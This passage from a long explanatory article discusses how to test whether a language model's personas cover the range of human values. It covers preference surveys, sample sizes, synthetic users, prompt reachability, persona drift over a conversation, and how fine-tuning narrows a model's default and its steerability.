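This still leaves the model to decide what counts as diverse, and its religious reply may be one that few believers would choose. Researchers can usefully draw on what other people have written instead. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets of options from Reddit comments that are relevant to the request but differ in meaning, popularity and emotional tone. Reddit has its own slant, however. Researchers can also add "none of these" to every set, with a box where people can write the reply they wanted. If U7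 and people like U7 keep choosing "none of these", the options are too narrow.

### The Community Alignment survey

Zhang and colleagues built their survey so that people could choose between values. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, wedding toasts and help with talking to one's mother, and offered four short replies to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For the other three, the researchers asked the same model for answers that reflected different views along one value axis, then picked one from each end and a balanced one. In 70% of the sets of replies, the axis was one of the two described earlier, and in the rest it concerned individualism or gender roles.

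They had chosen these dimensions after a pilot with about 200 people per country, who could write their own reply if none of the options suited them. For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, in a language of their country, and chose one reply to each.

A secular-rational or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of their scores. The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o labeled which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced reply. Its labels matched the researchers' for 80–91% of the replies that people had seen, depending on the language and axis.

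The 41% match is generous because it counts every user who scores at or above the models' lowest score on each axis. In the invented example, if P4, at (5,5), were the only persona, U1 to U6 would all count and the match would be 60%. If users counted only when a persona was within one point of them on both axes, P4 would cover just U5 and U6, or 20%.

Zhang and colleagues probably also lowered the figure by leaving out of the main analysis the cases where people picked the default Llama reply. They had a good reason, because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive and so gave those values two of the four replies in a set. But people picked the default over the three selected replies 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Including those choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, where the models already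 were, although many people in every country remained on the survival side.

Chance also contributes to the spread of human scores. On average, 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, or about seven per axis if they were evenly divided. Without the default choices, a typical American had about three scored choices on each axis. Even if everyone had picked at random among the three selected replies, averages of three choices would have had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores averaged many more prompts, so chance spread them much less. Some of the contrast between varied humans and uniform models must therefore be noise. Researchers could estimate this noise by scoring each person on half of their prompts and checking how well those scores predict their scores on the other half.

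### What narrow choices do to training

Zhang and colleagues also tested the case against narrow sets of replies by training models, so it doesn't depend on the human scores. They took opening messages from PRISM and gathered replies in three ways: four independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and four deliberately varied replies from one Llama model. GPT-4o then played a user with a single fixed value, such as tradition, and picked the reply in each set that best expressed it.

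The researchers trained two Llama models on these picks. They then measured how often each trained model's replies expressed the chosen value more than the original model's did. A score of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

| Source of the replies | Trained towards traditional values | Trained towards survival values |
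|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples, one model | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Original PRISM replies, 21 models | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Four varied replies, one model | 81.2% | 80.8% |

The simulated user's preference was clear in principle, but training on independent samples from one model had almost no effect. Replies from 21 models helped only a little, since the models mostly leaned the same way. The fault was in the choices offered, but a developer who saw those results might conclude that a model can't learn traditional values.

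The method also mattered. When the researchers put ten examples of preferred replies in the prompt instead of training the model, the smaller model reached only 52.5% for traditional values with the varied replies, and it stayed below 50% for survival values.

The same judge picked the replies and scored the results. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86% of the time on the traditional axis and 78% on the survival axis. This barely weakens the negative result, because the models failed to learn even the judge's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues accept that the positive result is weaker, since they tested only two axes and people differ in many other ways.

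They then used varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same replies. In PRISM, each person judged replies to their own messages, which makes it harder to separate differences between people from differences between conversations.

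The dataset has gaps that matter for a coverage test. One Llama model wrote all the replies. Participants needed to know some English, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The researchers told Llama to avoid politics, physical health, mental and emotional health, and human rights when it generated the preset prompts. Participants could raise these subjects in their own messages, but a developer who relies on the preset prompts will learn little about what a grieving user wants.

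### How many people to ask

Small groups need large samples. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one member is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

That is enough to show that the group exists, but the sample would include only three members on average, too few to show what the group as a whole prefers. A sample of about 3,000 people, the number that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in each country, would include 30 on average. The actual number would usually fall between 19 and 41, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 30 needs to survey about 4,000 people.

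Even with 30 people in a group, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way if half of them prefer the religious reply. If each person answers only 20 of 60 prompts, each prompt gets about ten answers from the group. Averages for the whole population can be noisy too. With random samples of 100 participants, Kirk and colleagues found that the ten most popular models were hard to tell apart.

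It is cheaper to recruit extra people from the small group on purpose, then give each of them less weight in the overall result. That works well for groups that recruiters can identify in advance, such as members of a particular church. It is harder for people like U10, who stand out because of an unusual combination of values. To find them, the developer could send a short questionnaire to a large sample and invite the people with rare answers to a longer study. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes several methods for choosing respondents as well as questions.

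### Answers that change

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies on a five-point scale, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were inconsistent, but they repeated their "much better" choices more often. The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to test models.

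Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, but it makes sense to ask how strong a preference is. In a coverage test, it is better to give weak preferences less weight than to discard them. Discarding them would leave only the people with the firmest views on each question, and the population would look more divided than it is.

People sometimes score the same reply differently without having changed their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to the same reply to the same message. One participant gave a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a reply that merely repeated their own words, which suggests that they hadn't read it carefully the first time. The paper attributes cases to the lack of a real opinion, an opinion formed on the spot, measurement error or a genuine preference. Only one case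 (2%) fell into the last category. Because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed, these results don't show how often people are inconsistent.

Users don't always answer the same question the same way, which limits how well any persona can match their choices. If someone repeatedly shown the same pair of replies picks the religious one 90% of the time, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Even a persona that always gives the religious reply will match only 90% of that person's choices. Developers should therefore repeat some questions, preferably days apart, and use how often the answers agree to work out the highest score a persona could get.

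### Why simulated people can't replace real ones

Surveying thousands of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play them instead. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, created 1,586 synthetic Americans by combining census records with personality traits and details written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then answered each question without seeing the synthetic person's profile, and rewrote the answer to suit that profile. The researchers assumed that the synthetic person would prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played that person and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

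That high figure mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people, and GPT-4's choices agreed with theirs substantially better than chance. But these participants were imitating the same written profiles, so the agreement shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas of how the person described would choose. It doesn't show how real people with those characteristics choose.

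A coverage test becomes circular if the model under test also writes the human reference. If the model has never learned to portray anyone like U10, then U10 will be missing from both the personas and the reference, and the model could still score 100%. Using a different model to write the reference only partly helps, because the 21 models in the survey by Zhang and colleagues behaved so similarly.

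There is more direct evidence that models are poor substitutes for human judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that language models and people judge long answers with citations quite differently, and that the differences vary by dataset. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model's stated preferences depend on how researchers ask and which model they use. It also notes that people are inconsistent too, so the question is whether models are worse than the people they stand in for, and answering it requires data from real people.

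Synthetic users have one advantage over real users, which is that they can judge new replies immediately. Human ratings apply to particular replies, so when a developer changes the model, nobody has rated the new ones. This makes synthetic users useful for finding faults in a test before people take it. For the final measurement, a developer can fit a preference model to real users' choices, check it against choices not used in the fitting, and use it to score new replies.

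Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, also wanted their reference to contain combinations of values that actually occur, so they gave the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to 959 Americans. From the responses, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. These profiles are useful for checking whether personas cover people with unusual values, but they can't show how common those people are, so a developer should keep the full sample as well.

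## Finding which behaviours prompts can reach

Surveys and recorded choices give each person a position in the value space. The developer also has to find out which positions the model's personas can take, which depends on the prompts the model receives. In the invented example, the developer doesn't yet know whether any prompt reliably brings out P5, at (2,2).

### Reachable from one context, controllable from all

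Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, borrow their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system by adjusting its inputs. The tester first fixes a starting context x₀ (whatever the conversation already contains), a set U of allowed prompts and a number of turns t. The tester also chooses a readout, which is a rule that turns the model's output into a measurement y. The reachable set is then

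R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some sequence of t prompts from U leads from x₀ to the measurement y}

Soatto and colleagues, among others, began building theories of this kind in 2023, but Cheng and colleagues think these theories often rely on impractical assumptions.

A readout for length can count words. For values, a sensible readout is the average position of the model's replies to a fixed set of realistic requests, because a single reply can't show a stable pattern. That average will almost never be exactly (2,2), so Cheng and colleagues accept any measurement within a stated tolerance.

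A model is controllable on a set of measurements if it can reach all of them from every starting context, which is a much stronger property than reaching them from one. A prompt might bring out P5 in an empty conversation but fail after twenty messages about tax returns. That failure wouldn't affect someone who picks a persona from a menu before typing anything, but it would affect someone who learns of a death while asking about tax. Since a single context can break the strict rule, Cheng and colleagues also define a looser one, which counts a measurement if the model can reach it from at least a share 1 − α of contexts.

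### How many prompts to try

Nobody can try every prompt, so the tester has to sample prompts and record where the model falls on the two value axes. Suppose the tester divides the axes into a 5-by-5 grid of cells, each two points wide. U7, U8 and U9 all fall in the cell that runs from 2 to 4 on both axes.

If a randomly drawn prompt lands in a given cell with probability at least p, then m draws all miss that cell with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N cells, the chance of missing at least one cell of this kind is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, the tester needs

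m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The formula includes N because m draws can land in at most m cells. For 25 cells, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is log(0.002) / log(0.99), or about 618.4, so the tester needs 619 samples. If each sample is a persona that answers 20 requests, that means 12,380 replies. When Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on one model, it gave 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough, so the formula is conservative.

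The test needs many more samples when behaviours are rare. Lowering p to 0.001 raises the requirement to 6,212 samples, while a finer grid of 100 cells raises it only to 757. With many dimensions, though, most cells become rare. Schwartz's ten values at five levels each give almost ten million cells, and by the formula the test needs at least that many samples. A set of 757 samples would still find every cell with a probability of 1% or more, since there can't be more than 100 of those, but it would reveal very little about the millions of others.

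The probability p depends on how the tester draws the prompts. If the sampler draws only job titles, an empty cell shows that job titles rarely lead there, but a sentence about the persona's faith might lead there every time. Failing to reach a cell is therefore never evidence that no prompt can reach it, however many samples the tester draws. Cheng and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't hold for a different distribution of prompts. To report an empty cell accurately, a tester would describe the sampler and say that it produced no hit in 619 draws.

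A single success isn't enough either, because models choose words partly at random. The tester should run the successful prompt again on new requests and count the cell as reachable only if the model's response falls in that cell in, say, nine runs out of ten.

To test controllability, the tester repeats this procedure from many starting contexts. With α = 0.1 and error settings of 5%, the corresponding formula gives 57 contexts. Each context needs about 1,000 samples for the whole test to have roughly 90% confidence, or about 57,000 samples in total. The tester then keeps only the cells that the model reached from all 57 contexts, which is stricter than the looser definition. A cell that the model can reach from 95% of contexts would be kept only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁷). Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, instead keep any cell that the model reached from at least a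 chosen share of the sampled contexts. For a coverage test, reporting the actual share for each cell is even more useful.

### What small models could reach

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on simple properties of text rather than values. In the main test, they asked three small models for a story with a stated level of formality from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the story missed the requested level, they sent the model a templated message saying whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns.

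Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range from at least 90% of the starting contexts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Feedback often made the models overshoot. When asked for 96% formality, Qwen3-4B produced sentences that scored above 99% on every attempt, and mostly changed only how the sentence ended. Larger Qwen models reached more of the range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

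Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but was not fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed the controllability test because its success depended on how the conversation had begun, which an average over contexts would have hidden. All three models are far weaker than current frontier models, so these results provide little evidence about how much of the value space a modern chatbot can reach. But they show that testers shouldn't assume that prompts can reach a behaviour, even a trivial one.

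Amo Alonso, who also worked on the earlier study, and Pavone reuse its result for Gemma3-4B prompted without examples. They describe the rest of the formality range as provably unreachable, and say that a certificate of this kind holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". That claim is too strong, because the same model reached the whole range once the prompt included five examples, and Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels.

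### Can users get the reply they want?

A sampler can find a prompt that no real user would think of. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measure what happens when people do the prompting. They split a user's loss into two parts:

best possible reply − reply the user gets = (best possible reply − best reply the model can produce) + (best reply the model can produce − reply the user gets)

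Each term stands for how highly the user would rate that reply. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose U7 would rate the best possible message of condolence 10 out of 10, and the best one the model can write 9. If U7 tries several prompts and the best message they get is one they rate 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A better base model might close the producibility gap, but U7 needs better instructions or a better interface to close the steerability gap.

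A language model can in principle produce any text, so strictly the whole loss counts as a steerability gap. To divide the loss usefully, a tester has to exclude replies that the model would almost never write.

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing what each user wants. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by showing someone an output sampled from the model and asking them to get the same model to reproduce it. The model has already produced the target, so any failure must come from steering.

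Their main study used ten image generators, 554 target images and 277 participants, who had five attempts per image. Other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the improvement was luck, since a language model that rewrote a participant's first prompt without seeing the target achieved 52% of the human improvement in the same number of attempts.

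A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixty-two participants saw a news headline and the model's rewrite of it in a particular style, then tried to get the model to reproduce the rewrite. They were not allowed to use words that appeared only in the rewrite. Across 118 rewrites, raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and participants' last attempts were not reliably better than their first.

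The language study is weak evidence about values. Its participants had to match one headline without using its words, whereas U7 would accept many condolences and could mention faith. The design would still suit a test of personas. People could read several of P5's replies and then try to get the same attitude from the model on a new subject. Any reply that expressed that attitude would count as a success.

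In another study, with 500 participants and one image generator, Vafa and colleagues found that people who picked between suggested variations improved their images more than twice as much as people who rewrote their prompts. A chatbot could likewise show a mourner three different replies and continue in the style of the one they chose.

### Labels, value descriptions and random personas

The tester also has to decide which prompts to sample. Demographic labels, such as "a 70-year-old Catholic woman", are easy to write and easy to compare with survey data. But people who share a label differ, and the model has to fill in whatever the label leaves out. Labels are a poor way to find U10, because no census category combines traditional belief with strong personal autonomy.

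A value description states the priorities directly, so the tester can write one for any cell of the grid. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, compared such descriptions with demographic labels for 22 American groups. They used 5% of the survey data to build a value profile for each group, then asked three open-weight models to predict the group's most likely answers to opinion questions. Profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points over labels alone. One model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups, but for groups defined by region, education or income, it did slightly better with labels. The comparison favours the profiles because they, unlike the labels, contain information from the groups' own answers. It also measured only how well the models answered survey questions.

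Random personas are useful when the tester doesn't know which cells to aim for. Nemotron Personas, for example, is a collection of 100,000 invented people based on American population statistics. Random draws from it give a plausible mixture of ages, jobs and places, but most of the people drawn will be fairly typical. By the sampling bound, a tester who relies on random draws needs very many to find an unusual combination of values.

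### Searching for better personas

The alternative is to search, using the results of each round to choose what to try next. Paglieri and colleagues searched for a program that writes personas, so that they could reuse it on new subjects.

Their program, a persona generator, takes a description of a situation and two or three axes on which people might differ. It gives each persona a rough position on those axes, then expands each outline into a full description. The language model Gemma 3 27B wrote the descriptions and played the personas. It answered each question by working out what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the persona was, and what such a person would do. The researchers cleared its memory between questions so that one answer could not influence the next.

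The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 50 questionnaires and set aside 10 for the final test. In each round, a candidate program wrote 25 personas per questionnaire, and they scored the spread of the personas' answers with six measures, including convex hull volume and dispersion. A system called AlphaEvolve then used Gemini to rewrite the program's code and kept the versions that scored best. The 500 rounds took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma.

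On the ten unseen questionnaires, the best program covered 82% of the space of possible answers, while four other methods covered between 44% and 73%. The program covered 75% and 81% with two models that were not used in the search.

The successful programs shared several features. Most spread the personas evenly over the axes before describing them. They replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions, and gave examples of how each persona behaved in different situations. Most also wrote in the first person, though the program with the best average coverage used the third. A developer who writes persona prompts by hand could adopt these features without running a search.

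Personas could cover the space of possible answers without resembling real people. Paglieri and colleagues checked for this with the comparison to real people described in the first section. They used a Big Five questionnaire, which measures five broad personality traits and had played no part in the search.

| Source of the personas | Personas within the human range | Human range covered |
|---|---|---|
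| A name only | 100% | 28.1% |
| Invented life histories | 100% | 44.0% |
| Random draws from Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% |
| A program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 for diversity | 100% | 54.1% |
| The evolved program | 98% | 62.9% |

A separate sample of real people covered 91.1% by the same measure, so the best personas reached about two-thirds of what was realistically possible. The evolved personas also matched the frequencies of human traits best, even though Nemotron Personas starts from real population statistics. Their lead over the single rewrite is less certain. It averaged 7 points across repeated resamples of the data, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.

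The test covered personality traits, and a generator that spreads those well may do less well with values. The generator also receives the axes it should spread the personas over. It could produce every mixture of religion and autonomy and still give all its personas the same view of family duty, as in the earlier three-axis example. A fair test should therefore include some axes that the generator was not given.

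### Answering in character and acting in character

The search rewarded personas for giving different answers to a questionnaire, which doesn't guarantee different behaviour, as Song and colleagues found with demographic personas. Paglieri and colleagues tested for a similar problem by having their personas tell jokes and respond to a car crash. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. The evolved personas reacted in more varied ways, and some were openly frustrated. The researchers compared the responses using embeddings and their own reading, and they acknowledge that a difference in style can show up in embeddings as a difference in meaning.

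They also had personas respond to two imaginary services, a meal-delivery app and an assistant for people moving to London. A language model listed the problems the personas raised, and the researchers pooled the lists from all methods. The evolved personas raised 77% of the pooled problems for the meal app and 79% for the moving assistant, while those from the single rewrite raised 74% for both. The difference for the meal app was within the margin of error. So the evolved personas kept some of their advantage in open-ended tasks, but it was small.

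This is another reason to place personas by their replies. Suppose a prompt describes a devout person who values security, and the resulting persona scores (2,2) on a questionnaire. If its replies to everyday requests average (5,4), it belongs with P4, and the developer hasn't yet reached P5. Any search the developer uses should also reward prompts based on where the persona's replies fall. Otherwise it may find prompts that produce the wanted questionnaire scores but not the wanted replies.

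### Side effects on other values

A prompt that changes the intended value may also change others. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat a request as a movement from one point to another and measure two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the result overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is how far the result moved at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance it actually moved.

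Suppose a persona at (8,8) receives an instruction to become more traditional while keeping its respect for autonomy. The target is (2,8), but the replies land at (4,5). The persona moved four of the six requested points on the first axis, so its miscalibration is 2/6, or 0.33. It also moved three unrequested points on the second axis. The total distance moved is 5, so the side effect is 3/5, or 0.6. A test that checked only whether the replies had become more traditional would count this as a success, even though U10 would get a persona that speaks of faith but also tells them how to mourn.

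Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 requests to rewrite texts by changing their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly shrank. Even for Llama 3.3 70B, which did best, the median side effect was 0.72. When asked only to make a text harder to read, it usually also made the text more formal. It made larger errors when a request went against that link, for example by asking for harder but less formal text.

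Generating several rewrites and keeping the best helped more than using more detailed prompts, which didn't solve the problem. With four attempts, a small Llama model had a lower median error than any of the tested models had with one. The small model could thus produce good rewrites, but it rarely did so on the first try.

Simple formulas can measure these properties of text. Values may be linked in the same way, since people with traditional beliefs are often also concerned about security, and their writing probably reflects both. If so, prompts will reach U7 more easily than U10, and the developer should test instructions that separate the two axes as well as instructions that move them together.

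### Values that barely move

Kim and colleagues tested how far prompts could move 32 values in ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. The prompts told a model to reply as someone who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then ranked each reply against reference texts. The researchers preferred ranking to direct rating because different models disagreed less often about whether the same text supported or opposed a value, 29% of the time when they ranked it and 48% when they rated it.

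Prompts shifted some values much less than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Models readily expressed more hedonism when told to, but were hard to prompt into expressing less. Security mostly moved down, probably because the models already expressed so much of it by default. Among the models, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved least, while Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most. Post-training, which can reduce steerability, may explain part of the difference between models.

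If the prompts tested don't change how strongly a model expresses a value, a different prompt still might. The requests may also have given models little opportunity to express that value. For instance, a question about a holiday may reveal plenty about hedonism but almost nothing about conformity. Gemma 3 was both the judge and one of the models that seemed easiest to steer, so a second judge would make the ranking of models by ease of steering more convincing.

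Kim and colleagues then gave the models five instructions at once, each about a different value. One was strongly positive, two were slightly positive, one was slightly negative and one was strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated the replies. Instructions to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. When universalism was the dominant value, conformity sometimes fell even though the researchers had asked for slightly more of it. So a developer can't assume that two instructions that work separately will also work together.

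### Personas that fade during a conversation

A persona can also express the intended values at first and then drift away from them. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations in which Gemma 4 31B played the user and either a Qwen model or one of two Llama models played the assistant. The conversations set self-direction against security or universalism against power. The researchers estimated how strongly the assistant expressed each value from its internal activity, using a simple program trained on texts labelled by value.

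All three assistants favoured self-direction and universalism by default. When the assistant's instructions and the user pushed for opposing values, the side that agreed with the model's default won in 39 of 48 comparisons. Even then, the effect often faded. In one condition, Qwen favoured self-direction over security by 2.10 on a standardised scale in the first turn, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards.

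The more worrying result for U7 is that personas could fade even when the user supported them. In the conversations about universalism and power, the smaller Llama model was instructed to favour power, and the user pushed for power too. The model leaned towards power for the first few turns, but by the seventh it favoured universalism again. Automatic reminders kept it favouring power, but in the conversations about security they did no better than a plain instruction. Changing the model's internal activity directly often held the value more steadily, but in some directions it made the model repeat itself endlessly.

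The users were simulated, and nobody checked the readings of internal activity against human judgements of the conversations. The readings also measure only the difference between two values, so a shift could come from either one. Still, the results are a good reason to measure a persona several times during a conversation, with users who agree with it and with users who push back.

The turn at which the developer measures a persona could change the coverage figure considerably. Suppose the developer finds a prompt that puts P5 at (2,2) in its first reply, but by the tenth turn its replies average (4,4). In the first reply, P5 is within one point of U7, U8 and U9, and the family covers 90% of the ten users. By the tenth turn, P5 is too far from all three, and P4 already covers the nearest user, U5, so coverage falls back to 60%.

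## Testing what fine-tuning adds to the range and what it removes

A persona that fades by the tenth turn depends on an instruction that the model has to keep applying. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters instead, so it might maintain P5 for longer. It can also reach positions that prompts don't. In the training experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning moved a small model much further towards traditional values than examples in the prompt did. But the same training may make other personas harder to reach.

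### Reachable within a budget

With unlimited data and training time, a developer can train almost any behaviour into a model. Training on a million letters by devout, security-minded writers would produce P5 from nearly any base model, but we would learn more about the letters than about the model. A claim that fine-tuning can reach P5 therefore needs to specify the training data, the number of training steps and how far the model may move from its starting point.

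The usual measure of that last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the fine-tuned model's probability of reply y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. The tester can estimate the sum by sampling replies from the fine-tuned model and averaging the logarithm. The sum is zero if the two models behave identically. The number of training steps can't replace it, because a thousand steps of one method may change a model far more than a thousand steps of another.

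It makes sense to report the range at several budgets rather than one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the invented model on replies in P5's manner, pausing at three points to test which personas prompting can still bring out.

| Training examples | Personas within reach | Coverage by the fine-tuned model | Coverage if users can also choose the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P1 to P4 | 60% | 60% |
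| 200 | P1 to P5 | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | P4 and P5 | 50% | 90% |
| 20,000 | P5 | 30% | 90% |

A developer who checked only for P5 would call all three fine-tunes a success. The right-hand column never falls because the original model is still available, which is one reason to consider offering a small set of fine-tuned models. At each stopping point, a full report would add the KL divergence on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, the default behaviour and a test of general ability. It would also repeat the training with different random seeds, since the result of a single run may be due to luck.

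### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

Supervised fine-tuning on one kind of reply narrows a model in an obvious way, by making that reply more likely and the rest less so. Reward training can do the same even when people's preferences are almost evenly split. It looks for the behaviour π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_base)

where β sets how weakly the training holds the model to its base. (Some methods use β for the strength of the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.) Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution for a prompt x:

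π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Σ π_base(y′ | x) · exp(β r(x, y′))

Training multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution, π*, is the best solution because the quantity to be maximised equals a constant minus (1/β) · KL(π‖π*), and the KL term is smallest when π equals π*.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a mourner a secular or a religious reply, and the secular reply gets 0.1 more reward. After fine-tuning, the odds of the secular reply over the religious one are exp(0.1β).

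| β | Secular reply | Religious reply | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.65 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52% of people preferring the secular reply. At β = 1 the trained model reproduces that split, but at β = 50 it gives the secular reply almost every time, as if nearly everyone preferred it.

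The formula treats every prompt separately, so it explains a narrow default but doesn't imply that the model will stop following instructions. A request for a religious reply is a different prompt, and a religious reply might earn the higher reward there. Training on neutral prompts could still make the model less responsive to such requests, depending on how the network generalises, and testing this requires an experiment.

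### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues ran that experiment. They distinguish default collapse, where a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where instructions to take another perspective stop working. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite poles of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving it flexible reflects a person's comfort with uncertainty. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making twelve runs. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, direct preference optimization to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human feedback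 to Llama 3.1. The training sets were small, with 219 to 254 questions per dimension.

The tests used new questions, including some about work and family, two topics absent from training. To test steerability, the researchers described a pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action for both poles. They also measured recognition by asking the model which action better fitted a stated principle, regardless of which action it would choose itself. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1.

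| Stage | Chooses the trained pole by default | Steerable | Recognises both poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training steps, each on a single question. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value, not just a set of answers.

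The 0.9% result makes the loss look larger than it is, because the trained models still followed instructions that agreed with their training. They failed the test because they chose the same pole when told to choose the other. They did better when they answered in free text, which a judge model rated from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning full agreement with the requested pole. When the instruction opposed the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the midpoint of 4. The free-text result is more relevant to a chatbot that writes condolences.

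The experiments with direct preference optimization are the most encouraging for developers because they show that training at low β can give a model a firm default and keep most of its other personas. Default collapse was almost complete at every β tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20.

With reinforcement learning, the researchers also varied how much the simulated annotators disagreed. At the highest β, the trained pole won by default on 92% of questions when the annotators were unanimous, 93% when they split 75 to 25, and 70% when they split 55 to 45. A dissenting quarter of the annotators had no visible effect because the reward model still scored the majority's answer higher on almost every question. These figures are less reliable than those for supervised fine-tuning, since the trained models often put less than half their probability on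 the two permitted answers. In free text, steerability fell with longer training but not with β, which is a good reason to report both.

Dierking and colleagues trained each model only once per setting and deliberately used a more one-sided training signal than any commercial developer would. Their results show which way such training pushes a model, but not how much range a deployed chatbot has lost.

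### Unable or unwilling

Steering a model toward a perspective may fail because the model can't identify the action that perspective calls for, or because it can but still chooses another. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed the recognition test. On a smaller number, they identified the action the perspective called for but didn't choose it.

The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions about both poles. Steerability came back and the default mostly stayed, as the table's last row shows. Free-text steerability also recovered, although 13% of the answers were malformed on average and one of the twelve models gave a valid answer only 21% of the time. The recognition questions closely resemble the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

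A second experiment weakens the case that fine-tuning reduces steerability by reducing recognition. The researchers took survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained a model towards one group at a time. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%. The evidence that this training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it helps.

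Recognition training may also help models that nobody has narrowed on purpose. On 50 questions that divide atheists from Protestants, the untrained model could take both sides 42% of the time. After one-sided training and then recognition training, it could do so 78% of the time. U7 might gain more from recognition training than from a fine-tune in P5's style.

### Setting the mix of views in advance

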